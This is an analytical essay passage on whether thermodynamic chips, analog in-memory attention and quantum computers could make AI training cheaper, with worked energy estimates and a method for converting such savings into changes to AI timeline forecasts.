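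Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, use the simplest kind, a Boltzmann machine, in which every variable is +1 or −1. The chip repeatedly redraws each bit, setting bit i to +1 with probability

σ(2β(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ + hᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the link to a neighbouring bit j, hᵢ is the bit's own bias and β is an overall scale. Suppose a pixel has one neighbour, with J and β equal to 1 and no bias. The pixel turns white with probability σ(2), or 88 per cent, if the neighbour is white (+1), and 12 per cent if it is black.

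A GPU needs several arithmetic operations and a random number for each of these updates. On the chip, resistors combine the neighbours' influence into a voltage, which controls a noisy transistor circuit. The circuit's output flickers between high and low, and the fraction of time it is high varies with the voltage almost exactly along the curve σ. The links form a chessboard pattern, so the chip can update all the black squares at once and then all the white ones.

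This works badly when a single model has to describe a whole dataset. If the data contain aeroplanes and dogs but nothing in between, a sampler that starts at an aeroplane would have to pass through many high-energy images to reach a dog, and almost never does. Jelinčič and colleagues therefore chain up to eight models. Each takes a noisy image and produces a slightly cleaner one that has to stay close to its input, so the sampler only has to move a short distance at each step. They estimate that the chain uses several orders of magnitude less energy than a single model on the same hardware.

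### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

The test task was to generate pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of clothing, with every pixel reduced to black or white. Each of the eight models used a 70 × 70 grid of bits, most of them linked to 12 others. The estimated energy per picture is

T × K × L² × E_cell

where T is the number of models in the chain, K the number of update rounds for each, L² the number of bits and E_cell the energy of one update. With T = 8, K = 250, L² = 4,900 and E_cell of about 2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules), a picture takes about 20 nanojoules.

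For comparison, the team ran several ordinary image generators on Nvidia's A100. For a small one with similar image quality, they measured about 150 microjoules per picture and calculated about 40 from the A100's specifications. The thermodynamic chip would therefore use about 1/7,500 as much energy by the measured figure, or 1/2,000 by the calculated one.

The team had built and measured only one part of the new chip, the random-bit circuit, which uses about 0.35 femtojoules per bit. It used physical models to estimate the other four-fifths of E_cell, which is the energy for combining the neighbours' signals, distributing a clock signal and charging the wires. The team accepts that its total is almost certainly too low, though probably by less than a factor of ten.

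The calculated GPU figure also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, at a tenth of the speed that Hoefler and colleagues give for 16-bit multiplication on the same chip. If the new chip used ten times more energy than estimated and the GPU ten times less than calculated, the saving would be about 20-fold. That would still be impressive, but it would lead to a very different forecast than a 10,000-fold saving.

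The saving was also much smaller on a harder task. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the team added an ordinary neural network to translate between photographs and random bits. The combined system matched a conventional generator whose network was nearly ten times larger, and used roughly a tenth of the energy. The ordinary network used most of that energy, so making the random bits more efficiently would hardly help. The image quality was also poor. The system scored about 60 on a scale where lower is better, and good generators have scored below 5 for years.

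Jelinčič and colleagues don't expect their present design to scale up by itself. Adding bits improved the pictures only if each bit also had more links, and links need wiring and use energy. The researchers are all affiliated with Extropic, which plans to sell products based on the work.

### The 2026 chips

Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) reports that the company has since shipped dozens of desktop systems containing X0, a small test chip, and has sent the finished design of a much larger chip, Z1, for manufacture. Z1 has 269,568 random bits, each linked to 16 others, and is meant to run on less than a watt. Extropic plans to give customers early access in 2027. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, discusses CN101, a thermodynamic chip made by another company, Normal Computing.

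The energy figures for Z1 come from Extropic itself. In July 2026 the company signed a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. The money would pay for, among other things, running Z1 clusters on generative-AI benchmarks (Extropic, 2026), so those demonstrations were still to come. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* also stresses that the 10,000-fold figure describes a future machine.

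### A language model on Z1

Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) estimates what Z1 could do for a small language model. It's a useful case because Extropic published enough of the calculation for others to extend it.

The model's layers multiply numbers by weights, add them up and pass the result through a squashing function. The average value of a random bit that switches between +1 and −1 can give the same result. If its neighbours make it +1 three-quarters of the time, its average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which the chip can estimate by sampling the bit repeatedly. Extropic assumes 32 samples per layer. Averages from so few samples are imprecise, but language models can tolerate fairly low precision.

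Z1 can't do the rest of the work, such as parts of the attention mechanism, so a conventional programmable chip called an FPGA does it. Per token, Z1 would use 8.74 nanojoules and the FPGA 285.78. An H100 running at 10 per cent of its peak speed would use 40,900. The layers on Z1 would use 4,680 times less energy than on the H100, but both chips together would use 139 times less, because the FPGA would account for 97 per cent of their energy use.

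These figures leave out the last step, in which the model scores every word fragment in its vocabulary. With that step run on the FPGA, Extropic puts the total at 136.4 microjoules per token. It gives no matching figure for the H100, but one can be calculated using its method. The model represents each token as 512 numbers and the standard GPT-2 vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so the step takes about 51 million operations. At 10 per cent of peak speed, the H100 would use another 91 microjoules for this step, bringing its total to 132.

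| H100 speed, as a share of its peak | Saving on the Z1 layers | Saving with the FPGA's work | Saving with the last step too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,680-fold | 139-fold | none (0.97) |
| 50% | 935-fold | 28-fold | none (0.19) |
| 100% | 468-fold | 14-fold | none (0.10) |

If a GPU did the last step instead, the whole system would use about 30 per cent less energy than a GPU alone. The last step takes an unusually large share of the energy here because the model is so small. In a large language model, it is typically a few per cent of the work. That would still limit the saving to between 20-fold and 100-fold unless a more efficient chip also did that step. The estimate also leaves out the energy for moving data between Z1 and the FPGA.

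The choice of which model to run on the GPU matters even more. Each output in the Z1 model depends on only four inputs, so fewer than 100,000 of the 11.55 million weights in its main layers can be nonzero. Extropic's estimate of the H100's energy use includes multiplying by all the zeros. GPUs do handle scattered zeros badly, but someone using a GPU would instead train a smaller, dense model that predicts text equally well, and that model might need far less energy. Extropic's own experiments suggest that dense models learn more from the same number of operations.

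The sparse models also predict text less well. The best one in Extropic's scaling tests had a loss of about 4.3, against 3.4 for the smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019. A loss of 4.3 is equivalent to choosing among about 74 equally likely word fragments, compared with 30 for GPT-2. Even if the chip reduces the energy needed to run a model, Extropic estimates that training a sparse model to match GPT-2 would take about ten times as much computation as training GPT-2 did. That estimate extends the trend almost fifty times beyond the largest run, and the tests leave out the rounding that Z1 would apply to the numbers passing between layers.

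### Attention inside the memory

The analog design deals with a different part of a language model. When a model writes text, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. To produce the next token, it compares a new list, the query, with every key to determine how much each value contributes to the output. A GPU has to fetch all the keys and values from memory for each new token, which takes time and energy.

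*Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (2024), by Leroux and colleagues, describes a way to compare a query with keys where the keys are stored. Each number in a key is stored as charge on a tiny capacitor in a memory cell called a gain cell. The stored charge controls how much current the cell lets through, and the query controls how long the current flows. The total charge that flows through the cell is the current multiplied by the time, so each cell performs one multiplication, and a shared wire adds up the results.

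For example, with a key of (1, 3) and a query of (2, 1), the first cell passes 1 microamp for 2 microseconds and the second passes 3 microamps for 1 microsecond. The wire collects 2 + 3 = 5 picocoulombs, the dot product that a GPU would calculate as 1 × 2 + 3 × 1. A circuit turns this charge into a pulse, and the pulses for all the keys go straight into a second array, which holds the values and combines them in the same way.

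Passing pulses directly between the arrays avoids a common problem with analog chips: converting signals into digital numbers takes a lot of energy and space. Each new token needs one score for every earlier token, so a long text would require many conversions. According to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), these conversions can cancel out the advantage of analog computing. The same review says that the gain-cell design reduces energy use by a factor of up to 10,000 and delay by a factor of up to 100, compared with GPUs. Paul Manea wrote that part of the review and also worked on the design, so the review isn't an independent check of these figures.

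The circuit is less precise than a GPU. Its cells store a limited number of levels, and it replaces softmax, the function that normally turns scores into weights, with a simpler one, so an existing model can't be copied onto it directly. Leroux and colleagues adapted GPT-2 to these limits in simulation and reported that it handled text about as well as the original.

The stored charges also leak. In the silicon version, a charge falls to 37 per cent of its original value in 5 milliseconds. If the rest of the model runs on a GPU that takes 10 milliseconds per token, most of the charge is gone before the next token arrives. Keeping a thousand tokens for the 10 seconds it takes to generate them, with a loss of at most 10 per cent, would require cells that hold their charge about 20,000 times longer. The designers say cells made with oxide semiconductors hold their charge several orders of magnitude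 longer, which might be enough. Otherwise the chip would have to keep rewriting its memory, which would use up some of the energy savings.

### How much of the model is attention

No published figure gives attention's share of the energy in a complete system with this chip, but counting operations gives a rough idea. For each new token, a standard language model does about 12d² multiplications per layer with its weights, where d is the length of the list that represents a token. Attention over n earlier tokens takes about another 2nd. Its share is therefore

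2nd / (12d² + 2nd) = n / (6d + n)

With d = 16,000, eliminating the multiplications in attention would save about 9 per cent of the total after 10,000 tokens (a medium-length document), 51 per cent after 100,000 and 91 per cent after a million.

Counting multiplications can understate the energy savings, because fetching data often uses more energy than arithmetic. A GPU that serves many users at once can fetch the weights once for all of them, but it has to fetch separate keys and values for each user. However, many newer models store far fewer keys and values than this formula implies, which reduces the energy attention uses on ordinary GPUs too.

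An analog chip would also need many cells. With d = 16,000, a hundred layers and a text of 100,000 tokens, the keys and values come to 320 billion numbers for a single user. Even at one cell per number, the chip would need half as many cells as an H100 has bits in its 80 gigabytes of memory. Newer models might need a tenth of this or less, but the chip would still have to be very large or handle only short stretches of text.

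Training doesn't have the same bottleneck, because a model in training usually processes all the tokens of a text at once and doesn't have to fetch the stored keys again for each one. Training also requires working backwards through the model's calculations to correct its weights, which the analog design doesn't do. But in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model learns from its own attempts at problems, and generating those attempts is inference. Inference that uses less energy could therefore reduce the energy needed for that stage, and would let companies run more AI systems doing research on the same power supply.

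### Price, production and software

Electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of owning an H100, so even a very large energy saving might not save much money unless a data centre is short of power. The purchase price matters more, but nobody outside Extropic knows what a Z1 system would cost, and Extropic leaves the number of chips out of its estimate. Each weight uses four of Z1's 2.1 million links, so a chip can hold at most about 530,000 weights. A model with as many nonzero weights as DeepSeek-V3 would need 1.3 million chips to hold them all at once. Loading different weights in turn would require fewer chips, but it would also mean constantly moving data in and out, which the design is meant to avoid.

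Production could be an advantage, though, because Z1 doesn't need the most advanced factories, and Extropic says older American ones have plenty of spare capacity. A chip that avoided the bottlenecks in Dean's forecast (packaging and high-bandwidth memory) could add to the world's supply of AI computing even if it were no cheaper than a GPU.

Customers would also need new software and, in Extropic's case, new models. Normal Computing's *ai inference needs new hardware* argues that chips based on probabilistic bits will spread slowly because users have to train models specially for them. Normal Computing is a competitor, but the objection is reasonable. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model would want to keep using it, so a chip that can't run that model would have to offer a very large saving to justify switching.

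### New chips and new algorithms

Extropic responds that today's models are the wrong test. Its *thermodynamic computing from zero to one* points out that GPUs became popular because they were good at graphics, and that researchers then designed AI algorithms to suit them. In a 2021 essay, Sara Hooker called this the hardware lottery, meaning that an idea can win because it suits the available machines, even if a better idea exists. If so, testing a new chip on a language model designed for GPUs doesn't show how well the chip would run algorithms designed for it.

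*From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026), for example, presents a diffusion method designed for a probabilistic computer working alongside a GPU. At each step, a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, runs a neural network and then draws a random sample. The mathematics doesn't determine how much of the work each part should do. Current models rely on the network and keep the sampling simple, which suits GPUs. A machine that samples with very little energy could use more elaborate sampling steps, in which many variables change together.

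The results from Jelinčič and colleagues partly support this argument. Their chain of denoising models uses far less energy than a single model on the same simulated chip, so a better algorithm greatly improved what the hardware could do. They found this algorithm without a finished chip. Researchers can simulate these chips on GPUs far more easily than they can simulate large quantum computers, so they could find a good algorithm before the hardware exists.

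The history of neural networks only partly supports Extropic's case. Banks were using them to read cheques in the 1990s, long before anyone trained them on GPUs, so the algorithm had already proved useful on ordinary computers when GPUs made it much faster. Thermodynamic algorithms have yet to do anything comparable, which is some evidence against them. However, the largest model in the Jelinčič paper had only about 50,000 bits. Extropic plans a cluster with a billion, and some methods may work only at that scale.

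A fair test would let each chip run the algorithm that suits it best and compare the total energy used for results of equal quality. The most convincing evidence would come from independent testers who ran models of several sizes on complete Z1 systems, measured the energy drawn from the power socket, and compared it with that of the most efficient GPU models for the same task. The case for new algorithms would be much stronger if the saving persisted as the models grew. If it shrank from thousands-fold to tenfold, as it did between the clothing pictures and the colour photographs, the chip would probably remain a specialised tool.

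For training cost, the test would also have to include the energy used to train the model. Thermodynamic chips might reduce that energy. The training method for Boltzmann machines adjusts the link between two bits by comparing how often they agree when the chip is given real data with how often they agree when it runs freely, and the chip could measure both by sampling. Jelinčič and colleagues did this sampling on GPUs, and their 10,000-fold figure doesn't include it. Training even a modest language model this way on real chips, for less than it costs on GPUs, would be a good reason to revise a forecast. If Extropic keeps to its schedule, outsiders could start trying in 2027.

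## From a result to a revised forecast: stages of evidence and a worked calculation

A theorem about quantum training, a simulated energy saving and a qubit count for breaking RSA differ greatly in how close they are to a machine that someone would pay to use. Before changing a date, a forecaster has to judge what stage a result has reached and how likely it is to lead to such a machine. The forecaster then has to convert the possible saving into months or days, which takes only a little arithmetic.

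### Google's five stages

In *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (2025), Babbush, King and colleagues at Google Quantum AI divide the path from an idea to a useful quantum computation into five stages. Research on basic limits, such as the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem, comes before the first stage.

1. Discovery: someone finds a new quantum algorithm and analyses it in an abstract setting, often by counting oracle queries or considering the worst possible input.
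2. Problem instances: someone can generate specific problems, even contrived ones, on which the algorithm should beat the best known classical methods.
3. Real-world use: someone finds a practical problem on which the advantage remains after all the constraints and overheads.
4. Engineering: researchers optimise the algorithm for that use and count the qubits, gates and hours it needs.
5. Deployment: people use it in their ordinary work because it is better than the alternatives.

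Some algorithms pass several stages at once. Shor's algorithm passed the first three almost immediately, because anyone can generate a hard problem for it by multiplying two large random primes, and people were already using such products to protect their data. Gidney's estimate for RSA-2048 is engineering work. No algorithm had passed the last stage as of November 2025. Babbush (2025) wrote in *The road to useful quantum computing applications* that no complete application had yet shown a conclusive advantage in hardware on a problem with real-world consequences.

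Babbush and colleagues also suggest testing papers on quantum algorithms by asking whether the researchers could run the algorithm and beat a classical computer if they had a quantum computer tomorrow. Many papers fail this test because nobody knows which inputs to give the machine.

### What a training claim would need

The quantum training algorithms are still at the discovery stage. To advance, Liu and colleagues' method would need a specific family of networks and datasets that meets its conditions and for which no known classical training method is as efficient. Encoding a factoring problem as a training problem would produce a case that is hard for classical methods, but it would provide no evidence about ordinary training.

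Even the linear solver of Harrow and colleagues has not reached the second stage, although the paper has more than 4,000 citations. Babbush and colleagues know of no family of typical inputs on which it has a convincing advantage, and no promising real-world use with more than a quadratic speedup. Picking matrices at random often doesn't produce an advantage, because the answer hardly varies from one matrix to the next. If the answer is always 0.5, give or take one part in 30 million, a classical computer can print 0.5, while a quantum computer would need about 10¹⁵ measurements to detect the variation by ordinary sampling. Classical algorithms also keep improving, and many of them work better than anyone can prove.

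Training does meet one of the framework's requirements easily. Babbush and colleagues argue that a computation is useful only if someone can check the quality of its output, which rules out sampling from random quantum circuits. Anyone can check a trained language model by measuring how well it predicts text it has not seen.

For the third stage, the advantage would have to survive in a real training run, or in an expensive part of one, with data loading and readout included. Babbush and colleagues say that practical problems where a quantum advantage survives have proved very hard to find outside codebreaking and the simulation of quantum systems. The algorithms come with long lists of conditions, and few people know both the algorithms and the industries that might use them. In their experience, starting from an industry's hardest problem and trying to invent a quantum solution rarely works.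 They recommend starting from an algorithm with a known advantage and looking for problems of the same form. By that advice, it would be better to begin by asking whether any step in AI development has the structure that a known algorithm exploits than by asking how a quantum computer could train a language model.

Tensor principal component analysis comes closer than most. The task, finding a hidden pattern in a noisy table with three or more dimensions, resembles some machine-learning problems. The quantum speedup is quartic, and hard examples are easy to generate. But by one estimate, a problem with just 100 variables would need 900 logical qubits and 10¹⁵ Toffoli gates. At 10 microseconds per gate, as on Gidney's hypothetical machine, the run would take more than 300 years. Babbush and colleagues list the algorithm's real-world application as unknown.

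The engineering stage takes a lot of work too. Several of the Google researchers spent well over a year on an 80-page paper that calculated the constant factors for an algorithm introduced in a seven-page one. A training claim would need a similar count for a named model trained to a stated quality, along with the price of the same training on GPUs available at the time.

Zhao and colleagues' result doesn't fit neatly into the framework, which covers computational speedups. Their proof constructs hard datasets, as the second stage requires, but it shows a saving in memory, with no advantage in running time to carry forward.

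### DARPA's test of the machines

An algorithm that passed the first four stages would still need a machine to run on. In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer by 2033. A computer is utility-scale if its computations are worth more than they cost. This is a better target for a forecaster than a qubit count because it takes cost into account.

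The programme has three stages of its own. In Stage A, a company describes its concept and can receive up to $1 million. In Stage B, it writes a research plan, sets out the risks and can receive up to $15 million. Stage A lasts six months and Stage B lasts a year, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025). In Stage C, government experts test whether the company can build the machine as designed and whether it will work as intended. The company can receive up to $300 million for this stage.

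As of 8 October 2026, six companies were in Stage C: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum. Seven were in Stage B and two, including Google, were in Stage A. The list is not a ranking, because companies joined at different times and DARPA takes a company off the list while it is between contracts. The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking* reports that IonQ's Stage C work runs through 2029. IBM expects to deliver its first fault-tolerant system that year.

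DARPA has become fairly optimistic. *DARPA Launches New QBI Solicitation to Evaluate Utility-Scale Quantum Computing Concepts* (Collins, 2026) reports that the programme's director said in March that a utility-scale machine by 2033 "now seems likely". On its own page, DARPA says that at least one company is more likely than not to succeed, but allows that none may.

Its reasoning is that different companies face different obstacles. If each of the six in Stage C had an independent 12 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.88⁶, or 54 per cent. If one obstacle could stop them all, such as the correlated noise that Kalai expects, that probability could be close to 12 per cent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how independent the approaches are.

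A machine could also pass DARPA's test without being useful for AI training. According to one estimate that Babbush and colleagues collect, simulating the FeMo-cofactor, part of an enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use, would take about 5 million physical qubits and nine hours. A few such valuable answers might pay for the computer, even if its arithmetic still cost billions of times more than a GPU's. Someone who accepts DARPA's estimate should therefore give a much lower probability to a machine that makes AI training cheaper.

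### Waiting for a demonstration

The simplest rule for a forecaster is to change nothing until someone shows an advantage on a relevant task, such as training part of a useful model for less than it costs on GPUs.

The field's history supports this. Babbush and colleagues recall that IBM and D-Wave both claimed in 2024 to have calculated physical quantities that classical computers couldn't. Several groups soon challenged the claims using fairly standard methods. Others have since simulated a 2025 result from Quantinuum. More can go wrong before a paper about an unbuilt machine lowers anyone's costs than with these claims, which came from existing machines.

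Waiting also saves a lot of reading. In 2019 two researchers argued that AI alignment researchers probably didn't need to understand quantum computing deeply. They expected it to act like a sudden increase in computing power, without a comparable advance in algorithms. One of them later wrote on a forum that error correction and other hardware requirements would reduce speed by about ten orders of magnitude, so a quadratic speedup was unlikely to help with general problems.

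His co-author added that a quadratic speedup shrinks when many machines share the work. Suppose a search covers 10¹² items. One classical computer needs about 10¹² steps and one quantum computer about 10⁶, a millionfold difference. If a million machines of each kind divide up the list, each has 10⁶ items to search, which takes 10⁶ classical steps or 1,000 quantum ones, only a thousandfold difference. This matters a great deal to AI companies, which train on huge numbers of chips at once. He did think that if quantum computing affected AI at all, it would mostly change the timelines.

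Another forum commenter was happy to assume that Scott Aaronson would alert everyone if quantum computers became relevant to AI, and to ignore the subject until then. That is a reasonable policy for someone without the technical background.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *The vast world of quantum advantage* that some quantum advantages can't be predicted using classical resources alone, which is a more surprising reason to watch the machines. They call an advantage predictable if there is enough evidence, before anyone has the hardware, that the quantum method will beat classical technology. The best evidence is a mathematical proof. Without one, theorists can show that the advantage follows from a widely believed conjecture, or calculate in advance how well the algorithm would do on particular problems.

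If training is one of these cases, forecasters won't get advance warning from a theorem. The lack of a convincing quantum training algorithm today is therefore weaker evidence against one than it seems. But the proof doesn't show that training is one of these cases, or how likely that is. It justifies keeping the chance above zero and paying attention when experiments start on larger machines, but not moving a forecast date.

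A forecaster who waits for a demonstration before revising a forecast will then have to make a sudden change that they could partly have anticipated. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a demonstration that would bring AI forward by ten months already has some reason to expect AI a little sooner. It can also be hard to decide which demonstrations are relevant. Multiverse Computing's quantum adapter ran on real hardware as part of a real language model, but it gave no reason to expect cheaper training.

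### Changing the forecast in small steps

A forecaster can instead adjust the forecast slightly each time a result moves to the next stage, in proportion to the chance that the result will eventually matter.

The argument for this is that a good forecast should equal the average of the forecasts the forecaster expects to hold later. In the example with a one-in-ten chance of a ten-month gain, the forecaster should already have moved the average date one month earlier. If the demonstration happens, the date moves another nine months earlier, and if someone shows that it can't happen, the date moves one month later. A one-in-ten chance of the nine-month change balances a nine-in-ten chance of the one-month change, so on average the forecaster expects no change.

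The probabilities are guesses, and small ones are particularly hard to estimate. Forecasters also risk revising in only one direction. A forecaster who moved the expected arrival of AI three days earlier for each of 50 papers a year would move it five months earlier every year, even if nobody built anything. To avoid this, the forecaster has to move the date later when a classical algorithm catches up, when a company misses a hardware milestone, or when years pass and a result is still at the same stage.

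I would expect most people to find this too much work for individual theorems.

It is still right to update beliefs in small steps, but the early steps are so small that the published forecast would look the same if the forecaster had waited.

### Preparing early

Some people should act before they expect a machine to arrive, because preparing takes years and being late would be very harmful. As with encryption, they have reason to take precautions even if the date they expect hasn't changed.

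The best argument for acting early is that large organisations move slowly. The Vanguard USA describes a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, on whether 24 major federal agencies were ready to replace their encryption. None had fully carried out the three preparatory steps the auditors looked for. Some lacked expertise in cryptography, and some had no process for listing the systems they would have to change.

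Waiting to prepare does much less harm in the case of cheaper AI training than in the case of encryption. An attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it in 2035, but a quantum computer that trains models in 2035 can't make AI more capable in 2027. Expensive preparations are therefore harder to justify, though cheap ones may still be sensible. For example, a government that tracks large training runs by counting GPUs could write its rules to cover other kinds of chip, even if it thought such chips would probably never matter.

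### Progress the forecast already includes

A forecast that extends a trend already assumes that researchers will keep making discoveries, so only progress that is faster or slower than expected should change it.

Suppose a forecaster expects better algorithms to cut the computation needed for training to a third over the next year. About ten papers that each save 10 per cent would do that, since 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35. When the first of those papers appears, the forecaster learns nothing new. If 20 such papers appeared in the year, the extra ten would be a reason to bring the predicted date forward.

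The same goes for resource estimates. Between 2012 and 2025, the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. If a forecaster already expected this trend to continue, a new estimate that is lower by that factor a year later should not change their forecast. It should change the forecast of someone who treated Gidney's number as final, who should also reconsider why they expected no further improvement.

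A saving from quantum computers or thermodynamic chips would add to a forecast based on GPU trends. But a forecaster who has already allowed for the chance of such a saving would double-count it by adding it again when the expected news arrives.

### From a saving to a number of days

If a share s of the cost of training becomes k times cheaper, the remaining cost, as a fraction of the original, is

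remaining cost = (1 − s) + s/k

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If half the cost falls tenfold, 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the total remains. If that half falls a thousandfold, 0.5005 still remains. To cut the total cost tenfold, a new machine has to speed up at least 90 per cent of the work.

The total saving is F = 1 / remaining cost. A company with a fixed budget can then buy F times as much effective compute. If effective compute is already growing g times a year, ordinary progress would deliver the same gain after t years, where gᵗ = F. Solving for t gives

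time saved in years = ln F / ln g

For example, if g = 15 and the leading company's computing grows 3.4-fold a year (Dean's figure), then algorithms improve about 4.4-fold a year, which is within the range that Ho and colleagues estimated.

Eliminating 2 per cent of the cost gives F = 1/0.98, so ln F / ln 15 is 0.0075 years, or about three days. A tenfold cut in the total cost gives 0.85 years, or about ten months. Even a tenfold saving, which would be extraordinary for any new chip, therefore equals less than a year of the progress already assumed in a fast forecast.

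The formula also applies to energy. Electricity is about a tenth of the cost of owning an H100, so an otherwise identical chip that used no electricity would bring AI forward by about two weeks, or by more if power were the scarce input. Oracle sketching reduces memory but not running time, so for a company that can already store its data, k is at most 1 and the time saved is zero.

The tenfold cut is far from certain, so the next step is to multiply by some probabilities. Suppose that a suitable machine has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in time. If it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that its advantage survives competition from classical computers, and if that happens too, a 10 per cent chance that it applies to most of the cost of frontier training. These numbers are only illustrative. Together they give

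0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01

One per cent of ten months is about three days.

The slower the growth, the more time any given saving represents. The last two columns below show the time saved by the tenfold cut, multiplied by the 1 per cent chance above and by a more optimistic 14 per cent (0.6 for hardware, 0.8 for surviving classical competition and 0.3 for relevance).

| Yearly growth g | 2% of cost removed | Cost halved | Tenfold cut | Tenfold cut, 1% chance | Tenfold cut, 14% chance |
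|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7 days | 230 days | 765 days | 8 days | 110 days |
| 15-fold | 3 days | 93 days | 310 days | 3 days | 45 days |
| 50-fold | 2 days | 65 days | 215 days | 2 days | 31 days |

A pessimist might choose 0.05, 0.3 and 0.01. With 15-fold growth, the expected gain is then about an hour.

The calculation should use the growth rate at the time the machine arrives. If growth slows to threefold a year by 2035, a tenfold saving in that year is worth about two years, even if it would be worth only ten months today. The formula also assumes a one-off saving. Hardware that kept improving faster than GPUs would raise g, and it would save more time the more effective compute still had to grow. For example, a further millionfold increase in effective compute takes 5.1 years at 15-fold annual growth and 4.6 years at 20-fold.

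### What the average hides

In the example with a 1 per cent chance, the result brings AI forward by ten months in one case out of 100 and changes nothing in the rest. The three-day shift is an average over those cases, so nobody should expect AI to arrive three days early. Someone planning for the most likely outcome can ignore the result, but someone planning for unlikely outcomes should consider the ten-month shift.

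The average also doesn't show which evidence would matter most. A theorem proving that no classical method could ever match the quantum one would raise the chance of surviving classical competition from 50 to 100 per cent. In this example, that would add at most three days to the expected gain, taking it from three days to six. Proof that the method applied to most of frontier training would raise the probability of that from 10 to 100 per cent, and the expected gain to about a month.

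The probabilities have to be conditional, as they are above, or multiplying them gives the wrong answer. For instance, if large quantum computers are more likely to appear in a world where GPUs have stopped improving, their advantage is also more likely to survive there. Raising the probability of survival from 50 to 80 per cent increases the result from three days to five. The hardware probability has to exclude early quantum computers that exist only because advanced AI helped to build them, since they come too late to affect AI's arrival.

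A forecaster can also attach the probabilities to Google's stages. Suppose that one newly discovered training algorithm in ten goes on to have convincing problem instances, that one in ten of those finds a real use in frontier training, that half of those still look worthwhile after a full resource estimate, and that a fifth of the survivors are deployed and cut the total cost tenfold. With 15-fold growth, the expected gain at each stage is:

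- After discovery, about 7 hours.
- After convincing problem instances, 3 days.
- After a real use in frontier training, a month.
- After a favourable resource estimate, two months.
- After deployment, ten months.

These figures are totals, so a result that moves from discovery to convincing problem instances should bring the date forward by slightly less than three days. Almost all of the change comes after someone connects the algorithm to a real training run.

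### Hardware that arrives too late

Timing limits all of these figures, because a machine that arrives in 2040 can affect only the part of a forecast after 2040.

One forecaster has a short timeline, with a median of 2028, a 95 per cent chance that AI reaches the chosen milestone before 2040, and 15-fold growth. Another has a long timeline, with a median of 2050, a 25 per cent chance before 2040, and threefold growth. For simplicity, we assume that AI eventually reaches the milestone in both forecasts.

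Now suppose both learn for certain that a new machine will cut the cost of training tenfold in January 2040. On the short timeline, the saving brings AI forward by 310 days in 5 per cent of cases, or about 16 days on average, and the median stays in 2028. On the long timeline, it brings AI forward by 765 days in 75 per cent of cases, or about 19 months on average, and the median moves from 2050 to 2048. If the machine has only a 1 per cent chance of arriving and working, the average change is about four hours on the short timeline and six days on the long one.

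These averages are slightly too high, because the machine can't move a milestone to a date before its own arrival. If AI would otherwise have reached the milestone in March 2040, the machine can save at most two months.

An earlier arrival date for the machine makes proportionally more difference to the short timeline than to the long one. Suppose the machine arrives in 2033, DARPA's target year, and that the short timeline puts 15 per cent of its probability after that date and the long one puts 90 per cent. The average change from a guaranteed tenfold cut then triples for the short timeline, from 16 days to 47, but rises by only a fifth for the long one. So someone who expects AI soon should pay more attention to news about when the hardware will arrive than to news about how fast it will be.

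The limit doesn't apply when work on quantum algorithms leads to a better classical one, as when Tang matched the quantum recommendation algorithm. Classical algorithms can run on existing computers, so if one of these made training much cheaper, it could change even a short timeline, and forecasters could test the claim on a GPU the same week.
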